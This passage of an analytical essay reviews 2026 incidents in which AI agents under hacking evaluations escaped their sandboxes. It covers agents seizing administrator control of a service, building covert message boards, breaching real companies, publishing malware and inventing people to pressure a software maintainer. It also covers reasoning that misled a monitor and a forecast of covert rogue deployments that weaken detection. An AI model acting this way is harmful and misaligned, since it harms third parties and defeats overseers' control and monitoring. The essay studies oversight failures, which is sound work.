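| 27 June | A security alert, traced to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
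| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the known routes, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The employees who responded on 27 June knew about both the message board and the test that produced it, more than any forecast had described. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and blames weaknesses in how it escalated them.

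A large company gets many security alerts, and the one on 27 June may not have looked special at the time. The repair in early July is harder to excuse. OpenAI treated the problem as a set of security flaws and fixed the ones it had found, but the agents still had impossible exercises and a shared service. They built a new message board within a day or so after testing resumed. An outsider might have asked why the agents were seeking administrator control, but no outside reviewer seems to have been involved at that point. METR's later inquiry did not cover the events during training in May or OpenAI's own investigation.

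### Anthropic's first three cases

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems on three occasions while looking for a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but incorrectly configured tests gave them access.

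In one case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after recognising that the target was real.

Anthropic at first called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It mainly blamed the test set-up because, it said, the models mostly thought they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

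The company's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and made it clearer that its surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it carried on in much the same way until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

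Anthropic's own employees corrected this mistake, but they knew that METR would examine the same transcripts. The correction made the company's models look worse, so it is evidence of candour. It also shows that a developer's first account can easily be too favourable to its product, even when the company is trying to be open.

Anthropic says its pre-release testing did not anticipate the incidents. The testing had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The sabotage pathways in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report would not have helped much either, since none involved a model attacking an unrelated company just to finish a test.

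Anthropic had noticed milder versions of the behaviour, though. Its earlier system cards described Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials and Claude Fable 5 finding excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business. I would be generous to give Anthropic half a mark for foreseeing the kind of failure, and I give it none for foreseeing the mechanism.

Anthropic had also acknowledged a more general gap. It found long, networked runs hard to test in a short time, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an outside commentary on an earlier model by the Institute for Security and Technology. The commentary adds that the most worrying behaviour had emerged only once employees were using the model. Anthropic had responded with a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the incidents took place in tests, during runs of about 10 to 34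 hours.

The institute argued that developers should rely less on testing before release and more on live monitoring. Anthropic later listed real-time monitoring among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner. The outsiders had therefore proposed a useful fix, although for models already in use.

Monitoring alone might not have been enough. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, and those that could block actions in real time reliably caught this behaviour. A second type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. METR's optimism about reading agents' reasoning therefore seems better justified at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

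### A fourth case, from January

In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The model had accidentally broken its target, which made the exercise impossible, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It tried eight times to abandon the task but had no way to. It then found someone else's machine, took administrator control of it and saw one person's private information. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

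Anthropic found this case itself, but might not have if it hadn't needed to prepare material for METR. As with the company's 2025 mistake about training, the outside reviewer helped mainly by prompting insiders to look again.

The date also affects how to read an earlier outside review. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 in February and March, the January attack had already happened, but nobody knew. METR's confidence rested partly on weeks of customer use without a major incident. The value of that record depended on how well anyone had searched for incidents, and Anthropic did not begin this search until 23 July.

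METR suspected that Anthropic might have missed something serious, and it was right, at least about an early version of the model. But METR had not suggested where to look. The January case also doesn't overturn METR's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, because the model was trying to finish an exercise and had first tried to quit.

### When the outsider builds the test

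An outside company, Irregular, built all four of the tests that went wrong. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says that either could have prevented the incidents by checking more carefully. Hiring outsiders gave Anthropic more varied tests than it could have built alone, but it also made this kind of misunderstanding possible.

As at the London clinic, the danger lay where one organisation's work met another's. Tern's developer might assume that a contractor has disconnected the test servers from the internet, while the contractor assumes that the developer wants them connected. Each could hold a thorough pre-mortem on its own work and miss the problem. They would be more likely to find it in a joint pre-mortem.

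Anthropic has since set requirements for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). METR also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone else during them (METR, 2026).

It is still unknown whether anyone had warned Anthropic or Irregular. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked the company this in August and complained on 2 September that it had not fully answered. He also asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. If anyone had, the incidents would look less like a failure to foresee the risk and more like a failure to act on it, as at OpenAI.

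METR may be able to find out, because its agreement with Anthropic lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The inquiry was due to last eight weeks from about September, with an option to extend. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December.

### AISI's own test

AISI didn't sell models and had plenty of experience testing other developers' models, but it made a similar mistake. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

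Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and said it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It did not anticipate that agents would use the connection to target real people.

The harmful actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July but did not say so publicly until a week later. OpenAI's public warning was evidently not enough to make AISI stop its own test, perhaps because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, while AISI's environment was open by design.

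AISI was an outside reviewer of the models, but it was the project team for its own test. It had chosen the set-up and used similar ones before, and its independence from Anthropic and OpenAI did not help it see the danger. Someone outside AISI might have questioned the internet connection.

AISI did notice its incident quickly. Its security staff spotted suspicious traffic three days after the harmful actions began and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI took 11 days to notice, counting from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, and Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three cases.

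### The scores

| Earlier analysis | Kind of failure | Mechanism | Likelihood | Change beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's forecast, against the Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Partly | "Plausibly" | None known |
| OpenAI's design for its test environment, against the same break-in | Yes | No | None published | Yes, but the restrictions failed |
| Anthropic's testing and system cards, against its four incidents | Partly | No | None published | A review that did not cover these tests |
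| AISI's decision to allow internet access, against its own incident | Partly | No | "Acceptable" | No |

METR scored best at predicting what would happen, but it was answering the broadest question. OpenAI's engineers had to protect one environment, and missing a single route out was enough for them to fail. A fairer comparison would have given METR the plans for that environment and asked how agents might get out. The table leaves out the OpenAI employees who saw the message board in May and June because they were observing a failure rather than predicting one.

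None of the four analyses gave a probability, so these incidents can't show whether insiders or outsiders were better calibrated. Cotra has since made a forecast that is somewhat easier to check, writing at the end of August that leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months (by the end of February 2027).

That forecast gives a date and a mechanism, in which agents recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. But a successful covert deployment would leave little evidence, so finding nothing in March would not prove Cotra wrong. Team B's claim about secret submarine detection had the same weakness. A developer could test the forecast more directly by having agents attempt such a deployment in a closed environment while people who don't know the details try to find it. METR also lists a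 second risk assessment exercise, covering August to October 2026, whose predictions anyone can score in the same way.
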